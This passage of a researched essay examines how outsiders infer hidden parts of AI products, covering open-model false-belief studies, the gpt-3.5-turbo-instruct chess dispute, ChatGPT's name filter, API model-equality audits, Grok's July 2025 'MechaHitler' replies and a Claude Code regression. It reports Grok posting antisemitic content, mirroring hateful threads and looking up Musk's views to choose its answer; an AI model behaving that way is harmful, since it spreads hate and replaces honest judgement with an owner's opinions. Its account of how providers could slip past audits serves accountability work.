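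Michaelov and colleagues respond that nobody should take a closed model's reported superiority at face value, because outsiders can't control for versions and hidden parts. Their objection is fair when two systems' scores are a few points apart, or when the claim is about the models inside the systems. It is less persuasive when a product does something that no open model can do, because the product did it regardless of what was inside.

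They accept this themselves for what they call existence proofs. A transcript can show that a product gave dangerous advice on a certain date, and a mathematical proof is just as valid if it came from a closed model. Researchers who want to know how chatbots affect the public should also usually study the chatbots the public uses.

The reply to Rogers is right about what AI systems can do, but it doesn't help much with the question about language. If a closed product scored 100% on the 192 passages, we would know that some combination of text, later training and software can do it, but we still wouldn't know whether text alone was enough.

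For false-belief research, the claims that each kind of access can support are roughly these:

| Claim | Closed product | Open weights | Open weights, training data and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| It answered the question about Maxi correctly on this date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It gets 75% of the passages right, and others can check | Only while the same version is available | Yes | Yes |
| It had no hidden instructions or tools | No | Yes | Yes |
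| Instruction training raised its score | Not reliably | If the earlier version is available too | Yes |
| The passages weren't in its training text | No | No | Largely, by searching |
| The ability appeared after a certain amount of text | No | No | Yes |

### What open weights and open data add

A researcher who has a model's weights can run a fixed version of it without anyone else's software around it, and can also change its internal activity. Kouwenhoven and colleagues made such changes in the instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. They measured how the network's internal activity differed between sentences with "thinks" and matching sentences without it, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed other stories. Adding it made the model better at stories where the character had missed the move and the last sentence didn't contain "thinks".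 Subtracting it helped with stories where the character had seen the move and the last sentence did contain the word. This is much stronger evidence that the model was responding to "thinks" than a comparison of scores would be.

Such work is common. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles found more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights.

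But researchers can't tell from the weights what the model learned from. OLMo 2's developers also published its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used the checkpoints to see when each ability appeared. The 7-billion-parameter model scored over 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion, thousands of times more language than a child hears by the age of ten, to stay above chance on the false-belief stories.

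Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2's checkpoints with those of Pythia, a family of models trained on about a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 despite its extra text. Only models with both enough parameters and enough training text improved. The researchers also found that later training helped the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 most on stories where the character had not seen the move and the last sentence didn't contain "thinks". They consider these stories the best test of reasoning about beliefs, so undisclosed later training in a closed model would be most misleading there.

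Published data can also show that a "base" model has learned from more than ordinary text. The last stage of OLMo 2's text training, before its official instruction training, included FLAN, a collection of datasets for teaching models to follow instructions. This stage made no clear difference to the false-belief scores, but checking that required both the data and the checkpoints.

The most direct benefit of access to the training data is that researchers can search it for the test itself. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched an index of the web pages in the training data for the addresses where the test passages are available. They found seven matches, but the saved copies of those pages didn't contain the passages. They also searched OLMo 2's and OLMo 3's later training data for the exact text of the stories and questions and found nothing. They didn't search sources that seemed unlikely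 to contain the stories, such as code and academic papers.

An exact search can't find paraphrases, and the 12 stories share a plot with Maxi's story and many others. A model could have learned from those stories that whoever leaves the room will look in the old place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text that contains no such stories and then giving it the test. Finding and removing all of those stories would require access to the training text.

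## Chess skill and forbidden names: inferring hidden parts of OpenAI's products

People outside OpenAI can't search the training text of its closed models or switch off the software around them, but they can watch how the products fail. In two well-known cases, people used such failures to guess whether a hidden component was at work. Many suspected, probably wrongly, that a secret chess engine was behind one model. Many later suspected that ChatGPT had a secret filter, and OpenAI partly confirmed this.

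### A chess player that only continues text

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. It is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, whereas a chat model replies to messages. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported on X that the new model played chess at about 1,800 Elo, the level of a good club player. Slatton had earlier given GPT-4, a chat model, long instructions and descriptions of the board, but it still lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead.

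Elo ratings predict results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a player rated $R_A$ can expect to score, per game against an opponent rated $R_B$,

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%.

To get a move from the model, testers give it a game record in a standard notation called PGN. The record starts with a header that names the players, often world champions, followed by the moves so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2." The model then continues the text with its move. The input doesn't list where the pieces stand, so the model has to work that out from the moves.

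Acher, in *Debunking the Chessboard*, ran the most thorough early tests, using the engine Stockfish at reduced strength as the opponent. The ratings below count a game with an illegal move as a loss:

| Model | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 439 | 16% | 1,696 |
| gpt-4 | 94 | 32% | 1,305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 30 | 93% | None |

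Acher estimated gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's overall Elo rating at 1,750, give or take 50. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in 72 of 73 games, so the completion format wasn't enough by itself to produce good play.

The 16% depends heavily on what counts as an illegal move. In 53 of the 70 games, the model wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White, or the start of it. In six it promoted a pawn without naming the new piece, and in five it began a comment. Only the remaining six games, 1.4% of all games, contained a move that the rules forbid. That is about one in every 3,800 moves, which is compatible with the result in *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini 2023), where the model made no invalid move in at least a few thousand on the chess site Lichess.

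In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish's lowest setting (*[Link] Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*). Çıtak (2024), in *Apparently, LLMs are really bad at playing chess*, reports that one small Llama model lost all 50 of its games and that larger open models did little better. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct kept winning, even when Dynomight made Stockfish stronger.

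We can't tell from these games how often the models broke the rules, because Dynomight's software hid most of the evidence. In a passage quoted by a reader at Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models*, Dynomight explains that the software let the open models choose only from legal moves. OpenAI's models got up to ten attempts to produce a legal move, and if they all failed, the software picked one at random.

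### Was there an engine behind it?

One old model played chess well and newer ones didn't, so many readers concluded that OpenAI had cheated. In a Hacker News discussion that crescit_eundo started, one commenter suggested that OpenAI had decided chess was a benchmark worth winning, added a special case for it, and left that out of later models. Others suspected that the interface recognised chess notation and passed the game to an engine such as Stockfish. Some pointed out that somebody had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations months before the release. The test suggests an interest in chess, but that interest could also have led OpenAI to put more chess games into the training text.

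The model's playing strength is some evidence that it doesn't use a chess engine. Stockfish at full power is rated above 3,500, and by the formula above, a player rated 1,750 would score about one point against it in 24,000 games. But OpenAI could have weakened an engine on purpose, as Acher did to provide suitable opponents.

The errors are harder to explain if a chess engine was choosing the moves. In 48 of the games where the model wrote "1-0", it was playing Black. Acher had Stockfish analyse those positions, and 44 were forced mates or clearly lost. An engine would still return a move in a lost position, but a text predictor would be likely to write "1-0", because the header in Acher's prompt already gave that as the result. The unfinished comments also fit text prediction. One began with the code for a clock time, and another with "Leko", apparently the grandmaster, as if the model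 were about to cite one of his games.

Acher also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often the interface picks something other than the most probable next piece of text. When Acher raised it from 0 to 0.8, the model's estimated rating fell from 1,742 to 1,519. We'd expect this if the moves came from a language model's probabilities. A chess engine's moves wouldn't depend on the temperature unless somebody had deliberately connected the engine to that setting.

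In his best test, Carlini took chess puzzles from real games and used a program to find another legal but absurd sequence of moves that led to the same position. The model did only about half as well with the absurd sequences. Apart from a few details such as whether a king has already moved, the history of a game makes no difference to the best move, so a chess engine should have done equally well with both. When White began with the Bongcloud, a terrible opening that brings the king out on the second move, the model also brought out Black's king, as people often do when they play this opening for fun.

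Not every change to the prompt affected how well the model played. Acher replaced the header with one for a less famous event and lower-rated players, and the model's estimated rating hardly changed, going from 1,742 to 1,752. The new players were still rated above 2,600, so good chess would still have been a likely continuation of the text. Carlini also thought the names and ratings mattered little, but didn't test this.

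Commenters on Hacker News proposed another test, which was to invent a new variant of chess and see whether the model could play it. Somebody replied that Stockfish would fail too. A result that both theories predict can't help to choose between them, and this also limits what the better tests can show. A commenter called derefr suggested that the model might hand chess games to a second language model trained mostly on chess, or switch on an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one subject. The predictions compare as follows:

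| Observation | One language model | Hidden engine | Hidden chess-trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of about 1,750 | Plausible | Only if weakened | Plausible |
| Writes "1-0" or starts a comment | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| Weaker at a higher temperature | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
| Weaker after an absurd sequence of moves | Expected | Surprising | Expected |
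| Fails at an invented variant | Expected | Expected | Expected |

The first and last columns are the same, so the games alone are no evidence against derefr's theory. The arguments against it are about the company. Another commenter asked why OpenAI would go to the trouble, and derefr conceded that if OpenAI had built such a system, we might have expected to see it in later models. Dynomight made a similar argument about the engine. According to derefr, the argument was that the arrangement would break easily and everybody at the company would know about it.

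### What a small open model adds

Much of the suspicion came from doubt that a text predictor could play chess at all. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, showed that one can. He trained a model with 50 million weights on only the text of 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time, without giving it the rules. It played legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's lowest level, which he puts at roughly 1,300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn, so the model wasn't replaying games from memory.

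Karvonen could also examine the network's internal activity. He trained linear probes, simple formulas that use this activity to predict what is on each square, and they were right 99.6% of the time. He then chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted it from the model's internal representation of the board, without changing the text. If the model relied on that representation, it should stop using the missing piece. After the change, its moves were legal on the board without that piece 92% of the time, compared with about 41% before.

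His experiments also help to explain Carlini's result with absurd move sequences. Carlini had suggested that strange moves might confuse the model about where the pieces were, or might lead it to predict the moves of weak players. When games began with 20 random moves, the win rate of Karvonen's model fell from about 70% to 17%. He then adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction that distinguished strong players' games from weak players', and the win rate rose to 43%. So at least in this small model, much of the loss came from predicting weak players' moves. Engines don't have this problem, and Karvonen reports in a forum comment that a stronger setting of Stockfish beat a weaker one 81.2% of the time, with or without 20 random moves at the start.

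We can put the effect of this evidence on the engine theory in terms of odds. If $D$ stands for the observed play,

$$\frac{P(\text{no engine}\mid D)}{P(\text{engine}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{no engine})}{P(D\mid\text{engine})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{no engine})}{P(\text{engine})}.$$

Someone who thought that text prediction could never produce good chess would have put $P(D\mid\text{no engine})$ near zero, and odd behaviour could not have outweighed that. Karvonen's model makes such a low figure unreasonable, though it doesn't show how OpenAI's model worked. It was also weaker than OpenAI's model, since its 64% score against a 1,300-rated opponent corresponds to a rating of about 1,400. That gap isn't very surprising, because Karvonen's model was far smaller and learned from weaker games than OpenAI may have used.

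*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, states that GPT-4's training text included chess games in PGN, but only games between players rated 1,800 or higher. Karvonen guesses that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection.

Acher took GPT-4's poor play as solid evidence that training a model for chat makes it worse at chess. But the models Acher compared may also have differed in size and training text. A second post by Dynomight suggests that the prompt format caused much of the problem. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that GPT-4o, a later chat model, played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct when it was given three examples of an input with a good reply and had to repeat all the moves so far before giving the next one. The chat model apparently had most of the ability but didn't show it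 when asked for a move in the usual way, which removes the main reason to think that one model had special help.

So a hidden chess engine is very unlikely, because OpenAI would have had to weaken it to club level, connect it to the temperature setting, and make it play worse after silly moves.

### Six names that ended the conversation

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that it couldn't write the name David Mayer. According to one news report in the AI Incident Database, it stopped partway through its answer, removed the text already on the screen and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." The chat then ended. Users soon found other such names. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Willison, 2024) lists five: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

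ChatGPT failed by deleting text from the user's screen and closing the chat. A language model trained not to discuss somebody normally produces a one-sentence refusal. It can't delete displayed text or close a chat, so other software must have done that.

404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left produced the same error. A search of the user's message for "David Mayer" would have found nothing, so the check for the name probably ran on the answer as the model produced it. This would also explain why users saw part of an answer before it disappeared.

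The comparison with OpenAI's programming interface also suggests that the block was outside the model. Ars Technica reported, in an article also in the AI Incident Database, that the names caused no trouble in the interface or in the Playground, OpenAI's website for developers. If OpenAI had trained the model to avoid the name David Mayer, the same weights should have avoided it everywhere. This reasoning depends on the app and the interface running the same weights, which outsiders couldn't check. But different weights wouldn't explain the vanishing text.

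OpenAI then confirmed part of this, saying that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. A spokesman said the company had fixed the fault. OpenAI said much less about the other names. Another report in the database quotes spokesman Metin Parlak as saying that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and that the company doesn't comment on individual cases.

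Ars Technica went further, describing the cause as a "hard-coded filter", meaning a fixed list of names in ordinary code. Its reporter Benj Edwards dated the filter to April 2023 and linked it to a defamation dispute with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, over lurid stories ChatGPT had invented about him. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called the explanation speculation, and Edwards replied in the comments that there was nothing false about it.

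A fixed list of names is a good guess at the cause. The error appeared consistently in every context. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the other names still triggered it after OpenAI had fixed David Mayer, as we'd expect if someone had deleted one entry. OpenAI said only that a "tool" had "flagged" the name, which could also describe an automatic system with a list of exceptions.

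The reasons for blocking each person are much less certain. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, but he told 404 Media that he hadn't sued OpenAI and that nobody from ChatGPT had contacted him. Techdirt connected one of the names to a request for the deletion of personal data. 404 Media found no obvious reason for blocking Zittrain. The New York Times had cited work by both law professors in its lawsuit against OpenAI, so 404 Media tested whether this explained the block by entering the names of other writers whose work the lawsuit cites. None of them produced an error. The experiments worked well for locating the block, but they could only rule out some reasons for it.

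### Errors, routes and formats

Errors can help identify a hidden part of a product when that part would fail differently from a language model. A chess engine doesn't start writing a comment, so that error suggests a language model chose the moves. Clearing the screen suggests other software is involved, because a model doesn't do that. Errors help less when both candidates are language models, as in derefr's theory, because their errors look much the same.

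Outsiders can come closest to an ablation by comparing different ways of accessing a model, since the programming interface leaves out the app's own software. But switching from one to another can change several things at once. The comparison worked for the forbidden names because the difference was so abrupt and specific. In chess it misled people because moving from the completion interface to the chat interface changed both the model and the format of the question.

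Testers can vary the format of their prompts to learn about the hidden part. Reaching the same chess position through different moves shows whether it uses the move history or only the board, and reversing a name shows whether a filter checks the question or the answer. Small formatting mistakes can also look like a lack of ability. Dynomight found that open models played much worse if the prompt ended with a space, because these models normally treat a space as the start of the next word.

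An open model that can do the same thing shows that the product's behaviour doesn't need a special explanation, though it doesn't test the product itself. Nobody needed such a model for the forbidden names, because a simple program can search text for a name.

All these methods start with behaviour that somebody has noticed, so a company could most easily hide a component that rarely acts. If Edwards is right about April 2023, the filter ran for a year and a half before it became widely known.

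### Testing whether an interface serves the right model

Statistical tests are more systematic, but they need something to compare the interface with, such as a model whose weights are published. Many companies sell access to these open-weight models, which include Meta's Llama. A provider can save money by running a smaller model under the same name, or by quantising the real one (storing its weights with less precision). A customer who suspects this can run the published weights and compare the answers.

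Single answers are no use for this, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin therefore compare whole distributions of answers. The test works like this:

1. Choose some prompts and collect several answers to each from the published weights, with fixed settings.
2. Collect answers to the same prompts from the interface, with the same settings.
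3. Measure whether answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from different sources do.
4. Calculate how large a difference chance alone would produce, and reject the provider's claim if the real difference is larger.

For the third step they use a quantity called maximum mean discrepancy. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two answers from the published weights, $z$ and $z'$ two answers from the interface, and $k$ a score for how similar two answers are. Then

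$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(y,y')]+\mathbb E[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(y,z)].$$

A simple choice of $k$ counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt match. Suppose each answer is one word, and the published model says "box" 70% of the time and "basket" 30%, while the interface says each word half the time. Two answers from the published model match with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Two answers from the interface match with probability 0.5, and an answer from the published model matches one from the interface with the same probability. The result is $0.58+0.5-2(0.5)=0.08$, whereas it would be zero if the two distributions were the same.

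For the fourth step, a tester can pool the answers to each prompt, then randomly relabel them and recalculate the difference thousands of times. If the true labels give a larger difference than 95% of the random ones, the tester rejects the claim at the 5% level.

With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantisation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tried it on 31 commercial interfaces that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

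Quantisation, a hidden system prompt, different sampling settings or a bug can each change the distribution, so the result doesn't mean that eleven providers cheated. The test shows that a product differs from its label, but finding the part responsible takes further investigation.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a provider can substitute another model in ways that are hard to detect. In 2025 Cai, Shi and colleagues found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that tests relying only on the text of the answers were weak against subtle changes, such as sending only some requests to the cheaper model. If a share $s$ of the answers comes from the substitute, every difference in probability is multiplied by $s$, and since the test squares these differences, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is multiplied by $s^2$. A provider that substitutes a tenth of the answers therefore reduces the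 signal to a hundredth, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it.

A provider could also recognise the test, since asking the same question ten times in a row is fairly conspicuous, and send those requests to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this repetition by requesting only one answer to each prompt. The tester scores that answer with the published model and ranks it among the model's own answers. If the interface runs the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts. A surplus of high or low ranks suggests a substitute.

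Cai, Shi and colleagues found that when a provider reveals the probabilities behind the answers, those probabilities give stronger evidence than the text. They also discuss secure hardware that can certify which program it is running. A certificate for the weights alone would not cover any filter or system prompt that the provider applies elsewhere.

None of this would have settled the chess dispute, because nobody outside OpenAI has the weights of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Testers can compare a closed model only with itself, on another date or through another route. This may reveal a change, but not what was there originally. Even with OpenAI's weights, a test on ordinary prompts would have missed the filter in ChatGPT unless an answer happened to include one of the six names.

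## Grok in July 2025: instructions, search results and the model as joint causes

OpenAI never fully explained why ChatGPT stopped at certain names. Elon Musk's company xAI gave a much fuller account after its chatbot, Grok, publicly praised Adolf Hitler in July 2025. xAI published the hidden instructions it blamed and said the language model was not the cause.

### Sixteen hours

Anyone on X, the social network xAI had bought that spring, can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt that weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

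At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI also changed code that affected the instructions @grok received. On Tuesday the account posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of its Nazi references came without prompting from users. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and switched @grok off at about 3.13 p.m., 16 hours after the code change. On Wednesday, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

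xAI apologised late on Friday. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page, reproduces most of the statement, which blamed neither the users nor the published line. The code change had accidentally added eleven old instructions to the prompt. xAI called this cause "independent of the underlying language model" and said that it had affected no other service that used a Grok model.

After "multiple ablations and experiments", xAI attributed the behaviour to three of the eleven instructions:

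- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should understand "the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response.
- It should "reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", and not repeat information from the original post.

xAI assigned two effects to the three lines together. They led Grok to ignore its "core values" for the sake of an engaging reply, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. It blamed the instruction about tone in particular for making Grok follow earlier posts in the thread when it should have refused. It didn't say what the line about political correctness did by itself.

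### Were the instructions a cause?

xAI deleted all eleven instructions, then simulated the posts and threads that had set off the offensive replies, and reported that the problem had gone. This is a good test, because it uses the original inputs, which outsiders couldn't have assembled so easily. But xAI gave no figures for how often Grok produced such replies with and without each line. Deleting the whole set also says little about the three lines in particular. Among the other eight were instructions to be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and "maximally based", slang for being unafraid of unpopular opinions.

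Outsiders couldn't check much of this. xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts in May, after an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, but Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the "tell it like it is" line doesn't appear in the published history. Comparing @grok before and after the shutdown doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model either. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, so the model changed along with the instructions.

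The Daily Dot reports that users shared strange replies dating back to 5 July, before the code change, but it gives too little detail to tell whether they were the same kind of fault. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who used to work at Twitter, judged a change in training to be a more likely cause than a system prompt. But he said this before xAI gave its explanation, when he had only the published line to consider.

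That line was probably not the main cause. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* quotes the revised instructions for @grok, which still include a version of it. Keeping it would have been reckless if xAI's own experiments had implicated it. On the simplest reading of the evidence, the old instructions were a cause, as xAI says.

### But for the model

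"Independent of the underlying language model" may well be true if it means that nobody had altered the model that night, but it is false if it means that the model played no part in the behaviour. The model generated every reply, and none of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. Many companies might tell a chatbot to match a customer's tone and be engaging, and such instructions would lead to praise for Hitler only with a model that would follow them that far.

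A common test for a cause, in law and everyday life, is the "but for" test, which asks whether the outcome would have happened without it. The instructions were a cause by this test if xAI's account is right. The model was too, because the replies wouldn't have appeared if it had not copied hateful posts. Where Grok was imitating a hateful thread, the thread was also a cause. The lack of an effective filter was another. Messing said he would have had a separate model check for hate speech, and xAI announced on 8 July that it had acted to ban such speech before Grok posts.

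We can write this as a product. Let $L$ be 1 if the old lines are in the prompt, $M$ be 1 if the model will follow them into hate speech, $T$ be 1 if the thread invites it, and $F$ be 1 if a filter catches the result. A hateful reply appears when $B=1$, where

$$B = L\,M\,T\,(1-F).$$

On 8 July, in such a thread, $L$, $M$ and $T$ were all 1 and $F$ was 0. Changing any one of the four makes $B$ zero. By this test, each factor accounts for the whole outcome, so asking what percentage belongs to the model makes no sense. The formula is too simple to cover unprovoked replies, but adding factors wouldn't make the percentages any more meaningful.

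The test can also miss a cause when something else would have produced the same result, as with AlphaGeometry and Wu's method. It could have missed the published line in this way, because xAI didn't say whether that line was in the prompt when it ran its ablations.

### The missing column

A better experiment would replay the threads of 8 July many times, with the old lines and with harmless ones, on Grok 3 and on other companies' models. The frequency of hateful replies would show where the unusual ingredient was:

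| Grok 3, old lines | Grok 3, harmless lines | Other models, old lines | What was unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Often | The lines |
| Often | Often | Rarely | The model |
| Often | Rarely | Rarely | This model's response to these lines |

xAI's account, if accurate, fills in the first two columns and rules out the middle row. But both of the other rows fit what xAI reported, and only the third column can separate them. The bottom row is an interaction between prompt and model, like those between harnesses and models in the medical experiments.

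No one seems to have published a test of the July lines on other models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that Grok 3 is no longer available, so outsiders can no longer run the complete experiment.

The New York Times came closest to separating the effect of Grok's instructions from the other causes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, it asked Grok 41 political questions through the programming interface, using system prompts xAI had published at different times. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, it named the left. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, as FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon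 Musk's preferences* (2025) notes. So the prompts changed the answers considerably, though not always in the direction Musk presumably wanted. But the Times varied the instructions on one company's model, and survey questions are much tamer than an angry thread on X.

Prompts affect other models too. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used a statistical test to compare answers given under two system prompts. In a trial with Grok 4's real prompt, the test detected all 37 changes to the prompt and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons without a change. With short religious prompts, it detected 73 of 77 changes in GPT-4o and 76 of 77 in Claude Sonnet 4. These results show that the answers changed, but not which model went furthest in following a bad instruction.

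Other studies give some reason to expect the bottom row. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes conversations in which users revealed their politics while discussing abortion, then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns mirrored the user's position on abortion. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested a prompt meant to make advice on quitting smoking more consistent across users. The prompt did so for Grok 4.3 but also reduced the number of facts in Grok's answers, which it did not usually do for the other five models.

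The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found large differences between six models in January 2026. It gave higher scores to models that refused antisemitic requests and explained why. Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok scored lowest, at 21, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*. None of these studies used the July lines, and they mostly tested later versions of Grok, so they make the bottom row plausible but don't establish it.

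Grok's own history is harder to interpret. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 1.1 million posts from threads involving @grok between March and October 2025. The study's software flagged only 366 replies (0.09%) as toxic. In most of them, Grok was playing a character at a user's request or imitating a user's profanity. One of the insulting replies gives the date as 17 March, nearly four months before the code change. It is weak evidence that the model already had a habit that the July lines strengthened, because those lines were old ones, and they or something like them may have been in the prompt in March too. The software flagged no attacks on ethnic or religious groups, probably in part because X had deleted the worst posts before anyone could collect them.

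### A surname from a search

A week after the shutdown, xAI acknowledged two faults in Grok 4. One of them brought MechaHitler back by a different route. From xAI's description, which Willison (2025) quotes, the steps were these:

1. A user asked Grok 4 for its surname.
2. The model had no surname to give, so it requested a web search.
3. The search returned pages about the viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".
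4. The model took the meme as information about itself and answered accordingly.

The search tool worked correctly, since the pages it found were relevant and Grok really had used the name. The model could hardly have given that answer without the search, because the meme began on 8 July, the day before xAI launched Grok 4, and so can't have been in Grok 4's training text. The answer depended both on the search results and on the model treating jokes about Grok as facts about itself. It also depended on posts by an earlier version of Grok, which reached the new version through news coverage.

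The other fault appeared when users asked for Grok 4's opinion. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. The visible record of the model's reasoning shows what happened:

1. The model noted that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help.
2. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for Musk's own posts on the subject.
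3. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts.
4. The model noted that it was checking whether Musk's views could guide its answer, and replied "Israel".

Grok 4's system prompt, which the model readily repeated, didn't mention Musk. For controversial questions, it recommended sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model looked up Musk's views because the prompt identified it as "Grok 4" from xAI, and its training data included the fact that Musk owned xAI. xAI later gave nearly the same explanation. The prompt gave the model its identity, the weights linked that identity to Musk, and the search tool found his posts.

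Small changes could produce a different result. When Willison replaced "who do you" with "who should one", Grok 4 ignored the one-word limit and produced a long comparison of both sides. In a run another user reported, it looked for Grok's own past statements instead of Musk's posts and answered "Palestine". These are single runs, and nobody edited the search results to see whether the answer would change. The model might also have recalled Musk's position without searching. So we can be sure the combination produced the search for Musk's posts, but less sure that the posts produced the answer.

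xAI responded to both faults by adding instructions. One told Grok 4 to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Another told it to avoid searching when users asked about its identity or preferences. But xAI also said, about the searches for Musk's views, that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). A new instruction can therefore suppress a fault that the company itself places partly in the model. The place where engineers can repair a fault most quickly isn't necessarily where it started.

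### Who benefits from "not the model"

xAI had a commercial reason to blame the old instructions. It sells access to its models to other businesses, and on 14 July, three days after the apology, it announced contracts with the US government, including the Department of Defense, as MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports. A buyer would find a stray piece of code on X much less worrying than a model with a tendency to praise Hitler.

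The explanation that old lines in the prompt set off the behaviour could be correct even if it is convenient. If it is correct, engineers needed to delete those lines and find out how they had got into the prompt. Retraining the model would have taken far longer and left the faulty code in place. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and found its political answers about as neutral as those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

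Business customers write their own instructions, though, and a shop could easily tell its chatbot to match the customer's tone and sound human. That shop has good reason to care whether any model would have behaved like Grok under the July instructions, or only this one. The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" seems to answer that question, but xAI's published evidence doesn't settle it.

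xAI is still responsible when its software is at fault, because software can't be held accountable. People at xAI wrote the old instructions, left them where a code change could bring them back, trained the model and connected it to a public account. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several parties can change a system prompt at any time without users being able to see it, so users could do little to protect themselves.

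After the incident in May, xAI had promised checks to prevent anyone from changing Grok's prompts without review. US lawmakers asked which checks xAI had introduced, and whether tests before the 4 July update had given any warning, in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office. xAI could answer both questions without knowing how other models would respond to the same instructions. The technical cause would matter more for responsibility if one company had supplied the model and another had written the instructions, but xAI did both.

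## Claude Code in spring 2026: a decline traced to the harness

Grok's failure was obvious within a day, but the decline that Claude Code users complained about for weeks in March and April 2026 was much harder to pin down. They found Anthropic's coding agent forgetful and careless, and many concluded that Claude itself had become worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that people had grown used to a tool that once felt magical and now noticed its flaws. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

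On 23 April, Anthropic gave a different account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributed the complaints to three changes in the software around the model and said the API was not affected.

### A setting, a bug and a sentence

The first change was to a setting called effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Code sends this setting with its requests. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, medium effort had been slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic added notices reminding users that they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

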